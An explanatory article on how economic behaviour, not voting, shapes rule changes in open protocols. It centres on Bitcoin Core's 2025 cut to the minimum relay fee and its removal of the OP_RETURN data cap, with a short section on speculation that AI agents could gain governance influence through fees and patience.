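# How autonomous agents could steer open-source protocol governance through economic behavior alone

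## How open protocols change, and where economic weight enters

An open protocol is a published set of rules that anyone may implement and use without permission. Email and Bitcoin are both examples. Bitcoin is a digital currency in which many thousands of independently run computers, called nodes, maintain a shared ledger. Ethereum is a similar network that also runs programs. Nobody owns these protocols and no legislature amends them. A rule is in force to the extent that participants' software applies it, and it changes when enough participants run different software.

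This leaves room for unofficial influence. A party that supplies a large share of a protocol's fees, traffic or holdings has economic weight, and the software's maintainers may end up fitting the rules to its habits without any vote. AI agents are programs that use a language model to pay, send messages and browse on someone's behalf. Whether fleets of them could steer a protocol this way depends on how rules change now, which varies a good deal with the kind of rule.

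### The layers, and who decides at each

| Layer | What it settles | Who formally decides | What a dissenter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus rules | Whether a block of transactions is valid | No single party: developers write the code, miners or validators (who add the blocks) may signal support, node operators choose what to run | Follow a separate chain |
| Relay policy | Which valid, unconfirmed transactions a node passes on | Each node operator | Differ, without splitting the chain |
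| Software defaults | The settings a program ships with | The maintainers who merge code | Change the setting or run other software |
| Operator-set parameters | Limits and prices, such as Ethereum's cap on computation per block | Validators, or whoever operates the service | Pay, or go elsewhere |
| Published standards | How mail servers, browsers and the like should behave | The chair of a working group, who judges "rough consensus" | Decline to implement the standard |

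Consensus rules are the hardest to change. A soft fork tightens them in a way that older software still accepts, while a hard fork loosens or replaces them, so every node must upgrade or end up on a different chain. According to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, a study of Bitcoin upgrades, neither has a formal procedure. The study sorts participants into six groups: investors, miners, protocol developers, media figures, users with their application developers, and "economic nodes", which are the exchanges, custodians and payment firms whose nodes receive large sums. Developers have the most say while they draft a change. Miners gain influence when they signal readiness in the blocks they produce (two past upgrades required 95% of blocks to do so), and economic nodes are strongest around activation. If a big exchange rejects a block, the chain built on that block loses much of its market, so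 the exchange's power grows with the payments it receives. Someone whose nodes receive no payments has very little of this power, however many nodes they run.

Changing a default takes far fewer people. Most Bitcoin nodes depend on defaults in Bitcoin Core, the reference software. Under its contribution rules, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposal after judging the general consensus of contributors. A change to the consensus rules also needs a numbered public proposal and extensive discussion on the mailing list. Even then, merging code does not change the network by itself. In a June 2025 statement, 31 contributors stressed that the software does not update itself and that users may run whatever they like (Bitcoin Core, 2025). The median node has historically taken about 40 weeks to upgrade, and the interval has been lengthening. Still, according to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*,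 the maintainers have something close to a veto because a rival program has such difficulty winning users.

The internet's technical standards come mostly from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has no formal membership and lets anyone take part. Its motto is "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a working group's chair asks whether the group has understood and answered each objection, rather than counting heads. Five people in favor can prevail over a hundred against if the hundred have no unanswered technical point. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a draft that the IETF has not adopted, explains that voting would invite ballot stuffing because participation is open. Agents that flooded a mailing list with support should therefore gain nothing. But the same draft lets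 a chair give weight to implementers' interest, and it ranks existing implementations and deployment experience above statements of intent. An actor that deploys something at scale thus produces the kind of evidence the process accepts, even if it has no standing in the group.

### One Bitcoin transaction, from wallet to block

Relay policy is easy to confuse with the rules about what Bitcoin permits, and most of the Bitcoin disputes depend on the difference between them. Following a single payment helps show that difference.

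To make a payment, a user's Bitcoin wallet selects coins the user received earlier and lists the recipients and amounts. The selected coins total more than the amounts sent, and the miner who confirms the payment keeps the difference as a fee. Block space is scarce, so miners generally prioritize transactions by fee rate, measured in satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per virtual byte (sat/vB). A transaction of 200 virtual bytes at 5 sat/vB pays 1,000 satoshis, regardless of the amount transferred.

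The wallet sends the transaction to a node, which applies two sets of checks. The consensus checks confirm that the signatures are valid and that nobody has already spent the coins. The policy checks are stricter and exist largely to protect the node. Bitcoin Optech's *Waiting for confirmation*, a 2023 series on transaction relay, describes the main ones: a maximum size, a short list of accepted formats, and a minimum fee rate, which the node checks before it verifies signatures. The minimum fee rate makes it expensive to flood the network with junk. The default was 1 sat/vB until Bitcoin Core lowered it in 2025.

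If the transaction passes, the node stores it in its mempool, a holding area for unconfirmed transactions, and announces it to neighboring nodes, which repeat the checks under their own settings. Otherwise, the node drops it without forwarding it. Each node therefore has its own mempool, and a payment sent over the public network reaches a miner only through a path of nodes that all accept it.

Miners then apply their own policy. They can leave out any transaction, and even an empty block is valid. They normally fill a block template starting with the highest fee rates, adjusting for transactions that depend on one another. A handful of mining pools, which combine the computing power of many miners, build most templates. When a pool finds a block, every node checks it against the consensus rules alone, so a payment that nearly every node would not forward under its relay policy is as final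 as any other once a miner has included it.

A filter on relay is therefore much weaker than a filter on mining. In *rfc*, Sjors (2025) proposed separate controls for the two in Bitcoin Core and quoted the developer Greg Maxwell, who said the software lacked them because its designers assumed that the two needed to match. Maxwell added that a mining setting would at least keep a transaction out of the operator's own blocks, whereas a filter on relay alone is "impotent". Another developer, Anthony Towns, objected to separation because a transaction that a node relays but will not mine might crowd out a conflicting one that it would mine.

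Node operators who don't mine still have reason to accept the transactions that miners accept, partly because rejecting them slows the relay of blocks. To save bandwidth, nodes send each other a block as a header and a list of short identifiers, and the receiver rebuilds the block from transactions it already holds. If a node has rejected transactions that miners later confirm, it must request them, which delays the block. Its fee estimates also suffer because they leave out some of the bids. Bitcoin Optech (2025) reported that one operator's nodes rebuilt blocks more successfully after adopting the lower minimum fee.

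A relay default is therefore largely a forecast of what miners will confirm, and node operators are worse off when the forecast is wrong. A user who can change what miners confirm can make an existing default worse for everyone who runs it, without persuading any of them.

### Exit, voice and four ways of acting on a rule

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how dissatisfied people influence an organization. They can leave (exit) or complain to those in charge (voice). *Effective Voice* (2020) applies this scheme to online communities and points out that people can do both, and that loyalty discourages exit and encourages voice. In a protocol, voice means code review, mailing lists and standards meetings. Hirschman's customers exert economic pressure only by buying less, but a protocol's heavy users have other options, some of which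 involve buying more.

One way to influence a default is to pay for transactions it discourages. Miners who want the fee will include them, and the default then becomes a poor predictor of what gets mined. The Bitcoin Core statement comes close to making this a principle, since its signatories held that relay policy should not block transactions with "sustained economic demand" that reliably reach blocks. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* likewise treats the power of an application's users as proportional to the fees they generate.

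Users can go around the default by sending transactions straight to a miner or by running nodes that seek out like-minded peers. The Bitcoin Core contributors who signed the statement said other software had shown how easily this defeats the filters of the vast majority of nodes. They objected that private channels favor large miners, because those are the ones users will bother to contact, and that a network relying on such channels would be easier to censor. These effects put pressure on developers to relax the default even if they have no sympathy for the transactions. The contributors conceded that filters had worked in the past against wasteful uses of block space, but said they work only while users and miners are content with the alternatives. The strength of a default therefore depends on how much someone will pay to evade it.

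Users can also burden a network enough to force a response, which may be a stricter rule. Bitcoin outputs worth less than the fee for spending them tend to remain indefinitely in the database of unspent coins that every node consults. Bitcoin Core responded with a "dust limit", under which nodes decline to relay transactions that create such outputs. Heavy use thus led to a restriction that the senders would hardly have chosen. The limit did not end the practice, and Bitcoin Optech mentions "dust storms" of thousands of transactions as late as 2020.

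The remaining option is to leave, which holders can do by selling and users by moving to another network. Evidence from online communities gives some reason to doubt how much leaving achieves. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, followed 316 Reddit communities that had seen conflict involving their moderators. They measured voice by negative posts about moderators, and exit by the share of regular posters who stopped posting for at least three weeks. Changes to rules or moderators were more common when voice was high. Their association with exit was minimal, and it changed sign under some definitions of exit.

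The comparison with protocols is loose. Reddit's moderators are volunteers, so unlike miners, who lose fees, they lose no income when a user leaves. Only about 1% of active users left in the typical period studied, so the study also has little bearing on the sudden departure of someone who supplies a third of the traffic. Still, it is evidence against assuming that those in charge will notice an exit or know what to change in response.

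### The claim about AI agents

CryptoSlate's *When immortal AIs start saving in Bitcoin forever* uses a thought experiment to explore how AI agents might gain power over a protocol in this way. Bitcoin's users die, spend and lose their keys. Suppose that some users were programs that did none of these things and would wait almost any length of time for a lower fee. In the article's example, a wallet merges 1,000 small coins in a transaction of about 68,100 virtual bytes. This costs about 2.04 million satoshis at 30 sat/vB and about 136,000 at 2 sat/vB, so waiting for the lower rate saves 93%. If users with enough money behaved like this, miners would adapt their templates to long quiet periods and sudden bursts of activity. The article describes the resulting pressure on governance as economic weight without "voting", and lists fee defaults, relay policy and infrastructure sponsorship as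 the areas affected.

Ahmad Shadid, founder of the O Foundation, made the claim most directly, saying that AI can influence Bitcoin through "client choice, miner interactions, and economic weight rather than ...". Shadid called the cap of 21 million coins and the proof-of-work system almost impossible to change, but expected norms and fee policies to shift. Magdalena Hristova of the crypto lender Nexo went further, predicting that savers that never die would "eventually dominate governance".

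Others in the same article expected the reverse. Jamie Elkaleh of Bitget Wallet thought agents would value predictability, keep Bitcoin's base layer unchanged and build new features on the layers above it. Charles d'Haussy of the dYdX Foundation also expected AI to reinforce the existing rules. A commentator writing as The Cryptory doubted the premise, arguing that agents "will use whatever they are coded to use".

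These industry figures are speculating. Several have products to promote, and none offered data on how agents behave. Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Shadid and Elkaleh both leave the core rules alone. Freezing a protocol would be a form of power, though it would be hard to detect in Bitcoin, where the normal outcome is no change.

One weakness of the thought experiment is that an agent that saves forever and seldom transacts pays little in fees, so its weight is that of an investor. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* ranks investors lowest in influence during the early stages of a rule change, before markets exist in which they can bet on rival versions. The mechanisms described above favor agents that spend heavily over those that hoard. CryptoSlate's article does include a test that could disprove its thesis. If agents visibly batch their transactions but fees in quiet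 periods still don't fall, their willingness to wait is not shaping the market.

### Three tests

Heavy use and rule changes often occur together, and it takes some care to tell steering from coincidence.

One way to test whether economic behavior changed a rule is to ask whether the rule would have changed anyway. Developers may have planned the change for years, or a fall in hardware costs may have made an old limit pointless. The timing of the change and the reasons decision-makers gave at the time help answer this question, but a case in which similar pressure produced no change helps more.

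Another is intention. Hirschman, quoted by the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2023), described a firm's recovery after customers leave as an "unintended by-product of the customer's decision to shift". Much economic influence on protocols may also be unintended. A trading program that pushes up fees until the operator changes the pricing has altered a rule without aiming to, and could not have chosen a different one. De facto governance power is the ability, without a vote, an office or the right to merge code, to change what most participants run, and it requires more than having side effects. However, an actor who notices a side effect may then start to produce it deliberately.

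The last test is who bore the consequences. In Bitcoin, the miner collects the transaction fee, while the operators of ordinary nodes supply storage and bandwidth and receive none of the fee. A payer and a miner can therefore agree on a transaction that profits them both and leave the running costs to thousands of people who had no say in it.

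## Bitcoin's minimum relay fee, 2025

In the summer of 2025, Bitcoin Core's developers cut the default minimum relay fee from 1 sat/vB to 0.1 sat/vB. Several of them had been reluctant only weeks earlier. The developers argued in public while one of them measured the network, which left an unusually good record of what changed their minds.

### Ten years at 1 sat/vB

Developers had last changed the default minimum relay fee in October 2015, when they raised it from 1 to 5 sat/vB and then changed it back four days later. Anthony Towns described this history in the discussion of RobinLinus's *Reduce minrelaytxfee to 100 sats/kvB* (2025), the first of two pull requests (proposed code changes) on the subject that summer. A bitcoin was worth about $250 in 2015 and nearly $120,000 by August 2025, so the same minimum fee was almost 500 times higher in dollars.

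Users had asked for a lower minimum before, but the default had stayed the same. In July 2022 a user now listed as ghost (2022), in *policies for default minrelaytxfee as experiment for a release*, suggested a trial version whose minimum would alternate between 0.001 sat/vB on odd dates and 1 sat/vB on even ones. In January 2025 Greg Tonoski raised the matter on the developers' mailing list. Sjors replied that the change would make any flooding attack 1,000 times cheaper, and that attackers now had more reason to disable nodes, since some nodes serve the Lightning network, a fast payment system built on Bitcoin.

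By mid-2025, demand for block space at 1 sat/vB was too low to fill the blocks. A miner with spare room earns more by accepting a transaction at 0.3 sat/vB than by leaving the space empty. Some users began to offer less than the minimum, and a few node operators lowered their nodes' minimum fee by hand so that these transactions could reach a miner. On July 24, one participant in RobinLinus's thread checked the neighbors of two nodes. Of the 284 neighbors that advertised a minimum, only 9 would accept 0.1 sat/vB.

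Those few were enough. Gloria Zhao, a Bitcoin Core maintainer with the username glozow, opened the second pull request, *policy* (2025), on July 31. She wrote that by some accounts up to 85% of miners were taking these transactions. Two weeks earlier, a participant in the first thread had put the figure at 20% of computing power. Another participant estimated that miners had confirmed over 200,000 such transactions in a month. These are rough figures, mostly from people who favored the change. A count by the developer darosior is more reliable because anyone with a node can repeat it. In one day's blocks around August 1, 93,302 of 401,684 transactions, or 23%, paid less than 1 sat/vB. That is almost half of the monthly estimate, so either the traffic had grown very steeply or the estimate was too low.

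The two pull requests, opened 18 days apart, contained the same tenfold cut in the relay minimum, but developers received them differently. In July the developer instagibbs wrote that the most persuasive argument would be that miners had departed from the default and block relay was suffering, provided that the risk of attack was acceptable. Darosior saw a non-trivial change for little gain, but was open to it if the low-fee traffic proved lasting. Sjors opposed making the change without more research, but conceded that "we may not have a choice" if miners moved first, as they had when they adopted a looser rule on replacing transactions before Bitcoin Core did. By mid-August instagibbs endorsed the approach because miners had taken it up, and darosior called the case obvious. Maintainers merged Zhao's version on August 15, released it in versions 29.1 and 30.0, and later adapted it for the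 older 28 series.

The comparison is imperfect. RobinLinus's code was incomplete and its author was busy moving apartments. In the contributors' statement of June 2025, many developers had also already committed to the principle of relaying transactions that miners reliably confirm. But reviewers had said beforehand what evidence would persuade them, and they changed their position when they saw it. They very likely would not have merged the cut that August if miners had kept to the old minimum.

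### Compact blocks and the cost of a strict default

The evidence that emerged concerned compact blocks, the lists of short identifiers from which nodes rebuild each new block. A node searches its mempool and a small extra pool of transactions it recently replaced or rejected, then requests only what is still missing. The developer 0xB10C runs monitoring nodes and publishes the results in *Stats on compact block reconstructions* (2024). In one log entry, a node rebuilt a block from 3,986 transactions it already had, one that came with the block, and six that it had to request.

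Requesting missing transactions delays the block. On 0xB10C's machines, which sit in well-connected data centers, the median block took about 15 milliseconds to rebuild when nothing was missing and about 130 when something was. The node must also check the signatures of transactions it has never seen, which it would otherwise have done while they waited in its mempool. It can't supply missing transactions to the next node until it has validated the block itself, so the delays add up as the block crosses the network. When a default is stricter than what miners accept, most nodes lack the same transactions, so these delays occur across nearly the whole network.

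In early June 2025, 0xB10C's nodes had to request transactions for about 40–50% of blocks, and the average request was under 10 kilobytes. By early August, they had to do so for about 70% of blocks, and the average was close to 800 kilobytes. Darosior responded in glozow's thread by suggesting bringing the change to the version already in use, without waiting for the next major release.

0xB10C then moved one node, bob, to the new default on August 22. Bob's mempool had no low-fee transactions at first, but after a few days it rebuilt far more blocks than the other nodes did without requesting missing transactions, except on September 6–8, when it did poorly. 0xB10C switched the remaining nodes on September 17, and they improved too. 0xB10C later regretted leaving none on the old setting for comparison. The best evidence therefore comes from a single node, during the four weeks when only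 bob ran the new default.

How much a node gains from a lower fee setting also depends on its neighbors. The developer Greg Maxwell lowered the setting before the merge and found block reconstruction better but still poor, because few other nodes were relaying the transactions. Another operator, who lowered it on August 20, had better results and rebuilt 2,032 of 2,489 blocks in September without requesting missing transactions. Early adopters get only part of the benefit, and each new adopter makes the looser rule more useful to the rest. This gives the default setting considerable influence, since it moves many operators who would not have acted on their own.

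### How cheap an attack may be

Someone who wants to flood every node with data can rent servers and send it directly, or broadcast valid transactions that the nodes forward to one another. Zhao (2025), in *Changing the minimum relay feerate*, treated the minimum fee as the price of the network's bandwidth. The pull request's criterion was that flooding the network by broadcasting transactions should cost more than renting servers to do it.

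A transaction of 1,000 virtual bytes takes up between 1,000 and 4,000 actual bytes, because the fee formula counts signature data at a quarter of its size. Sending it to 100,000 nodes uses between 0.1 and 0.4 gigabytes of bandwidth. Commercial hosts charge roughly 10 cents per gigabyte, so this traffic would cost between 1 and 4 cents on rented servers. At $100,000 per bitcoin, 4 cents is 40 satoshis, or 0.04 sat/vB. The new default minimum fee for this transaction is 100 satoshis, two and a half times that upper estimate.

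Whether a minimum feerate passes Zhao's test depends on the price of bitcoin. In *Changing the minimum relay feerate*, David Gumberg recalculated the cost of relay for each major release since 2019, using 9 cents per gigabyte. The cost was 0.49 sat/vB in May 2019, 0.21 in December 2022 and 0.03 in August 2025. A minimum of 0.1 would therefore have failed the test in 2022, regardless of how many miners favored it. On Gumberg's figures, it would fail again if bitcoin fell below $36,000. Towns similarly estimated that it would fail if bitcoin fell below about $40,000 or the number of nodes tripled.

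Raising the minimum again would be awkward because transactions already signed at the lower rate could get stuck, and developers can't change the default in software people are already running. Users and miners who push a default down therefore have an advantage over anyone who later wants to raise it.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker pays the fee, which happens only if a miner confirms the transaction. If nodes relayed transactions at 0.1 sat/vB and miners refused anything under 1, an attacker could use the network's bandwidth almost for free. Miners' acceptance of fees below 1 sat/vB therefore created the pressure for a lower default and was also part of the argument that the lower default was safe.

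### What the miners stood to gain

A block holds about a million virtual bytes, so a full block at 0.1 sat/vB pays the miner 100,000 satoshis, or 0.001 BTC, in fees. The subsidy, the new coins that a miner receives with each block, is 3.125 BTC. A full block of these low-fee transactions adds about 0.03% to the subsidy, and they may slow the block's spread through the network.

While a miner's block is delayed, a rival may find a competing one. Blocks arrive every 600 seconds on average, so each second of delay brings roughly a 1 in 600 chance of a rival block. A miner who lost every such race would lose an average of 3.125 ÷ 600, or about 0.0052 BTC, of the block subsidy per second of delay. A full block of minimum-fee transactions earns 0.001 BTC in fees, which justifies a delay of at most 0.001 ÷ 0.0052, or 0.19 seconds. If the rival wins only half the time, the limit doubles to 0.38 seconds.

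One extra request took about 0.115 seconds on 0xB10C's machines, so two in succession would use up the 0.19 seconds. Zhao examined a day's transactions under 1 sat/vB and found that they paid an average of 0.35, which is above the minimum. A full block at that rate would justify a delay of about 0.68 seconds. Miners probably came out ahead, but by very little. The danger is also smaller for a large pool, because it never races against itself and can win a race by finding the next block. *Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) records such a race in March 2026, in which the pool Foundry found two blocks in a row and displaced one block each from AntPool and ViaBTC.

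The payers also spent little. Filling every block for a day at 0.35 sat/vB would have cost about 0.5 BTC, or $50,000 at $100,000 per bitcoin, and these transactions took up only part of the space. The low bids worked because blocks had room. In a busy week, higher bids would have crowded them out and, as instagibbs pointed out, the default would have made no difference. Immortal savers behave in much the same way in CryptoSlate's thought experiment, but ordinary users here needed no unusual patience, since about a quarter of the day's transactions were getting through at the lower rates.

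There is little sign of a plan. Some participants wanted the default changed and circulated lists of nodes that would relay low-fee transactions. But Towns complained that nobody had tried to justify or coordinate the change before it caused problems. Most of the senders presumably just wanted to pay less. The senders as a group do not meet the stricter standard of de facto governance power, which requires more than side effects. The pools come closer because each chose its own minimum fee.

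### The case against following the miners

Luke Dashjr, who maintains Bitcoin Knots, the main alternative to Bitcoin Core, opposed both pull requests. Dashjr wrote that "Everything below 1s/vB is spam" and that protection against flooding was already too weak at the old rate. Dashjr also rejected the argument based on bitcoin's price, saying that the dollar had fallen while bitcoin had at best kept its value. The claim about bitcoin is wrong on any ordinary measure. RobinLinus replied that bitcoin had outperformed gold and stocks, and Peter Todd pointed to its price in Big Macs.

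The spam objection has more merit. One opponent observed that most of the low-fee transactions involved runes and inscriptions, tokens and files recorded on the Bitcoin ledger. Others worried that a lower fee would enlarge the database of unspent coins. Supporters answered that ordinary users benefited too, for instance by merging many small coins into one, which shrinks that database. Todd's own timestamping servers were also sending transactions below 1 sat/vB. Zhao did not change the dust limit, partly because systems built on top of Bitcoin depend on it. Towns wanted a few years of evidence that miners would consistently accept 0.3 sat/vB before loosening the limit at all.

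Another objection was that if developers change a default because miners ignore it, miners can get rid of any default they like. A participant in *Changing the minimum relay feerate* asked whether the remaining limits should also go once miners began to confirm free transactions or huge blobs of data. Zhao answered that the cost of an attack sets a floor. Miners can accept fees too low to keep the network safe, because they bear only a small share of the burden of relaying transactions, and developers should not lower the default to match. When policy is stricter than safety requires and keeps nodes from receiving transactions that miners will confirm, developers should loosen it only as far as necessary.

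This limit is real and had some effect. Zhao considered 0.05 sat/vB, which would still have passed the test, but saw no need for it because 97% of the cheap transactions already paid at least 0.1. But the limit covers only what developers can price, such as bandwidth, and there is no agreed figure for the harm done by a token or an image. Towns, who supported the cut, also thought that efficient block relay should not be the main factor in choosing defaults. That view is hard to reconcile with the timing, since the relay figures plainly created the urgency.

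Participants also disagreed about whether miners follow nodes or nodes follow miners. BitcoinMechanic, who opposed the change, argued that miners mine what nodes relay. The developer Murch replied that no popular software relayed these low-fee transactions by default, yet they were in the blocks. Both were partly right. Most confirmed transactions do follow the defaults, but this episode shows that a default can fail when around 3% of nodes ignore it and a few large pools are willing to mine the transactions. Another critic, 1ma, was alarmed that only five or six pool operators had in effect set aside the rule, because the same few might one day enforce a blacklist under pressure.

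Knots addressed the symptom differently. Its version 29.1 let the extra pool hold up to 32,768 transactions, with a default size of 10 megabytes, while Bitcoin Core keeps 100 transactions. A node with a bigger pool can rebuild more blocks without relaying everything they contain. But nodes normally don't send a neighbor transactions below the minimum fee it advertises, so the larger pool helps more with transactions that a node rejects for other reasons.

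### Adoption, and a relapse in 2026

The new default spread slowly. *Measuring minrelaytxfee across the Bitcoin network* (2025) reports three crawls of the nodes that accept incoming connections. The share advertising a minimum of 0.1 sat/vB was 2.0% on September 10, 3.9% on September 15 and 27.7% on December 17, when 65% were still at the old default. The share was higher among nodes reached through the privacy networks I2P (51%) and Tor (31%) than among those on ordinary IPv4 addresses (17%). The crawler recorded what nodes advertised and sent no test transactions. The median node usually takes about 40 weeks to upgrade, and at that pace most would have the new default by the summer of 2026.

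In September 2025, a participant listed the mining pools ViaBTC, F2Pool, MARA, Ocean and SBI Crypto as still refusing transactions at 0.1 sat/vB. Low fees lasted anyway, and in the autumn of 2026 Towns put the cheapest transactions in the next block at around 0.4 sat/vB, well below the old minimum.

Earlier in 2026, 0xB10C had described compact block reconstruction as "far from perfect, but also not horrible", with nodes requesting tens of kilobytes on average. Reconstruction worsened sharply in mid-July. For about three months, nodes could rebuild only 1–5% of blocks without requesting missing transactions, although they requested roughly 100 kilobytes per block, far below the 2025 peak. Towns objected to calling compact blocks broken because nodes were still rebuilding most blocks in under a second.

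One operator examined eight hours of traffic and found 22,024 missing transactions in 59 blocks, almost all of them mints of runes. The node's policy had rejected none of them for their format, so a strict default was not the cause this time. No neighbor had announced 56% of them before the block arrived, and another 37% belonged to chains that conflicted with versions the node already held. 0xB10C infers that someone was minting runes as cheaply as possible, at about 10 satoshis each, and pushing long chains of these transactions straight to nodes. Someone else, on this account, kept spending the outputs that linked the chains in order to stop the minting, so different nodes ended up with different versions. The pushing stopped on October 18, 2026, and block reconstruction improved the same day.

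The missing transactions from those eight hours would have paid between 10 and 40 satoshis each, less than 0.01 BTC in total. One or two parties can evidently degrade block relay across the network for that little money, perhaps without caring whether they do. The disruption did not lead to a new relay default, because developers had no strict setting to relax. In 2025, by contrast, a simple concession was available, and it reduced the problem.

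Developers are also working on a way to weaken this kind of pressure. Gumberg's draft change has nodes send compact blocks together with the transactions that a neighbor probably lacks. In a 2025 trial, a node receiving such blocks rebuilt 98% of them without a further request, compared with 62% for the sending node, which did not receive the extra transactions itself. Gumberg estimated that 93% would have avoided a second round trip after accounting for network limits on message size. If most nodes did this, a gap between relay policy and mining practice would slow blocks much less, and developers would have less reason to change relay policy to match what miners do.

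## Bitcoin's limit on stored data, 2014–2025

Most Bitcoin outputs hold coins that someone can spend. Nobody can spend an output that begins with the instruction OP_RETURN because, as OAK Research explains, that instruction ends the script that would otherwise release the coins. People use these outputs to attach data to a transaction, such as a timestamp or a record of who owns a token. Nodes don't keep these outputs in their database of unspent coins, but the data stays in the block.

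Bitcoin Core began relaying OP_RETURN outputs by default in March 2014, with a 40-byte cap on their data, according to Thesis' *OP_RETURN WARS*, a chronology of the dispute. Developers later raised the cap to 80 bytes, or 83 with the surrounding instructions. The cap applied only to relay, so a miner could always confirm a larger output. Towns (2025) described the cap as a way to encourage people to store a file's hash instead of the file itself. A hash is a short fingerprint of the file, and a 32-byte hash can represent a gigabyte of data.

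### Ways around the cap

In January 2023 the developer Casey Rodarmor launched Ordinals, a protocol for storing images and text in the witness, the part of a transaction that normally holds signatures. The cap on OP_RETURN never covered the witness, and data there gets the same 75% fee discount as signatures. However, each stored file, known as an inscription, also needs a setup transaction. *Limit ScriptPubkey Size >= 520 Bytes Consensus* (Towns, 2025) reports that inscriptions are cheaper than OP_RETURN only for files above about 143 bytes, which implies that the setup adds about 107 virtual bytes (143 ÷ 4 + 107 ≈ 143). A 10,000-byte image therefore takes up around 2,600 virtual bytes as an inscription and 10,000 in an OP_RETURN output.

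Users can also disguise data as a public key, 32 bytes at a time. No one holds the matching private key, so the output is unspendable, but nodes can't distinguish it from a real one, so their operators must store it in the database of unspent coins forever. In *Addressing community concerns and objections regarding my recent proposal* (2025), Antoine Poinsot, a Bitcoin Core contributor with the username darosior, found that fake keys cost the payer slightly more than an OP_RETURN output of the same size. The small price difference gives users only a weak reason to choose OP_RETURN, which is less harmful to node operators.

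Someone who wants a large OP_RETURN output can also bypass ordinary nodes. The mining company MARA accepts such transactions through a website called Slipstream. Peter Todd's Libre Relay, a modified version of Bitcoin Core, relays them without applying the cap. In May 2025 Slipstream was charging 6 sat/vB, so by Poinsot's calculation 10,000 bytes cost about 60,000 satoshis, or $60 at $100,000 per bitcoin.

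### Citrea's 144 bytes

Citrea is a rollup, a chain that processes transactions itself and records data on Bitcoin. *Clementine*, by Bal, Aumayr and colleagues, describes the bridge that lets Citrea's users withdraw coins to Bitcoin. The bridge depends on operators, who handle the withdrawals, and on watchtowers, at least one of which must be honest. A dishonest operator might claim to have made a payment in a block that is not on the Bitcoin chain. A watchtower can then publish a cryptographic proof that a chain with more computing work behind it does not contain that block. The proof and the figure for total work together take up 144 bytes.

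Citrea's design needed to store 144 bytes, 64 more than the 80-byte cap on OP_RETURN data. Ava Chow, a Bitcoin Core maintainer, wrote as achow101 (2025) that the design used one OP_RETURN output and two ordinary outputs that were unspendable. The sizes match, since 80 bytes in the first and 32 in each of the others add up to 144. Slipstream was a poor alternative because a watchtower has to meet a deadline and would depend on a miner's willingness to take its transaction, whereas the public network of nodes offers many routes to many miners.

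In *Relax OP_RETURN standardness restrictions*, Poinsot (2025) cited this design on April 17 as evidence that the cap encouraged a harmful practice. Poinsot said the cap had also failed to deter data storage, and proposed dropping it. Sjors Provoost replied in the thread that there was a precedent, since developers had based the 80-byte figure on the needs of Counterparty, a token system that would otherwise have put its data in more harmful outputs. Provoost saw no point in raising the cap to 144 bytes, because another project would need slightly more within a year. Provoost wrote that protocols that often exceed a limit put "pressure on that limit".

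Citrea had very little economic weight when this happened. Poinsot described its bridge as recently announced and wanted to act before such applications went live, since their developers would have little reason to rebuild them afterwards. Watchtowers would publish the 144 bytes only in a dispute, so a bridge with honest operators might never produce the transaction. But Citrea had published a design that would place a small permanent burden on every node. That burden counted in the designers' favor even though they did not need to buy much block space or even ask for a new default. *Optimistic payout in BitVM implementations like Citrea* (2026) notes that Citrea was running on the main Bitcoin network by April 2026.

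The influence of Citrea's design is hard to judge. Todd's 2023 proposal to remove the same limits had failed, which suggests that Citrea made some difference. But by 2025 developers had also watched two years of inscriptions, and services for bypassing the cap were easy to find. Citrea may also have had alternatives to the workaround. On May 12 Towns complained that nobody had analyzed them. He sketched one in which the watchtower would publish only a block hash and a figure for total work, and a challenger would generate the proof.

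### Two pull requests

Poinsot asked Todd to reopen the 2023 proposal. On April 27, *Remove arbitrary limits on OP_Return (datacarrier) outputs* (petertodd, 2025) proposed deleting both the cap and the settings that let operators choose their own. Todd argued that Slipstream and Libre Relay had made the limits easy to bypass. The proposal drew many objections, many of them from people who had never contributed code. Several contributors who could accept a new default also opposed removing the settings. Zhao closed the pull request on May 12 because there seemed to be agreement on keeping the settings.

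Greg Sanders (instagibbs) had already opened a replacement on May 2. It kept the settings but marked them as deprecated, so developers discouraged their use and might remove them later. It also allowed several OP_RETURN outputs in one transaction and set the default cap at 100,000 bytes, the size limit for any transaction that nodes relay by default.

Zhao merged it on June 9. Writing as glozow, she gave two main reasons: nodes had been relaying harmful forms of data storage while refusing a less harmful one, and a policy stricter than what miners confirm encourages large businesses to make private arrangements with large miners. Her reply to the objections began by citing Resnick's document on rough consensus at the IETF, which treats answering objections as more important than counting supporters. Bitcoin Core released the change in version 30.0 on October 10, 2025.

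### What "sustained economic demand" covers

Three days before the merge, Bitcoin Core published the statement in which 31 contributors opposed blocking transactions that have "sustained economic demand" and reliably reach blocks. They described the purposes of relay as predicting what miners will confirm, helping blocks spread quickly, and letting miners learn of transactions that pay fees. A default that excludes fee-paying transactions that miners accept works against all three purposes.

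Within relay policy, this is close to a rule that paying users get their way, but payment is not enough unless miners reliably accept it. The signatories also kept the right to refuse transactions for technical reasons, such as protecting nodes from attack, keeping block building efficient and preserving formats that future upgrades will need. They called the activity they would tolerate "largely harmless at a technical level", but they did not endorse storing data. Nothing in the statement would let a payer change a consensus rule.

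Developers still decide what is harmless, and they have not specified how much demand is enough or how long it must last. Sjors Provoost came closest to giving a number in the discussion of separate relay and mining settings. He suggested, as an example, that nodes might have begun relaying a disputed type of replacement transaction once miners with more than 10% of computing power accepted it.

Large OP_RETURN outputs did not clearly meet the demand condition. Towns counted 15,003,149 OP_RETURN outputs between block 900,000, in early June 2025, and block 915,843, on September 22, and only 131 of them exceeded 83 bytes. Poinsot argued that the case for lifting the cap did not depend on how many people were bypassing it, since some developers were choosing fake keys instead. By contrast, in the fee dispute that same summer, 23% of one day's transactions paid less than the default minimum.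 The statement therefore explains the fee cut better than it explains the lifting of the cap, which it accompanied but which was justified more by avoiding harm.

### The case for keeping the cap

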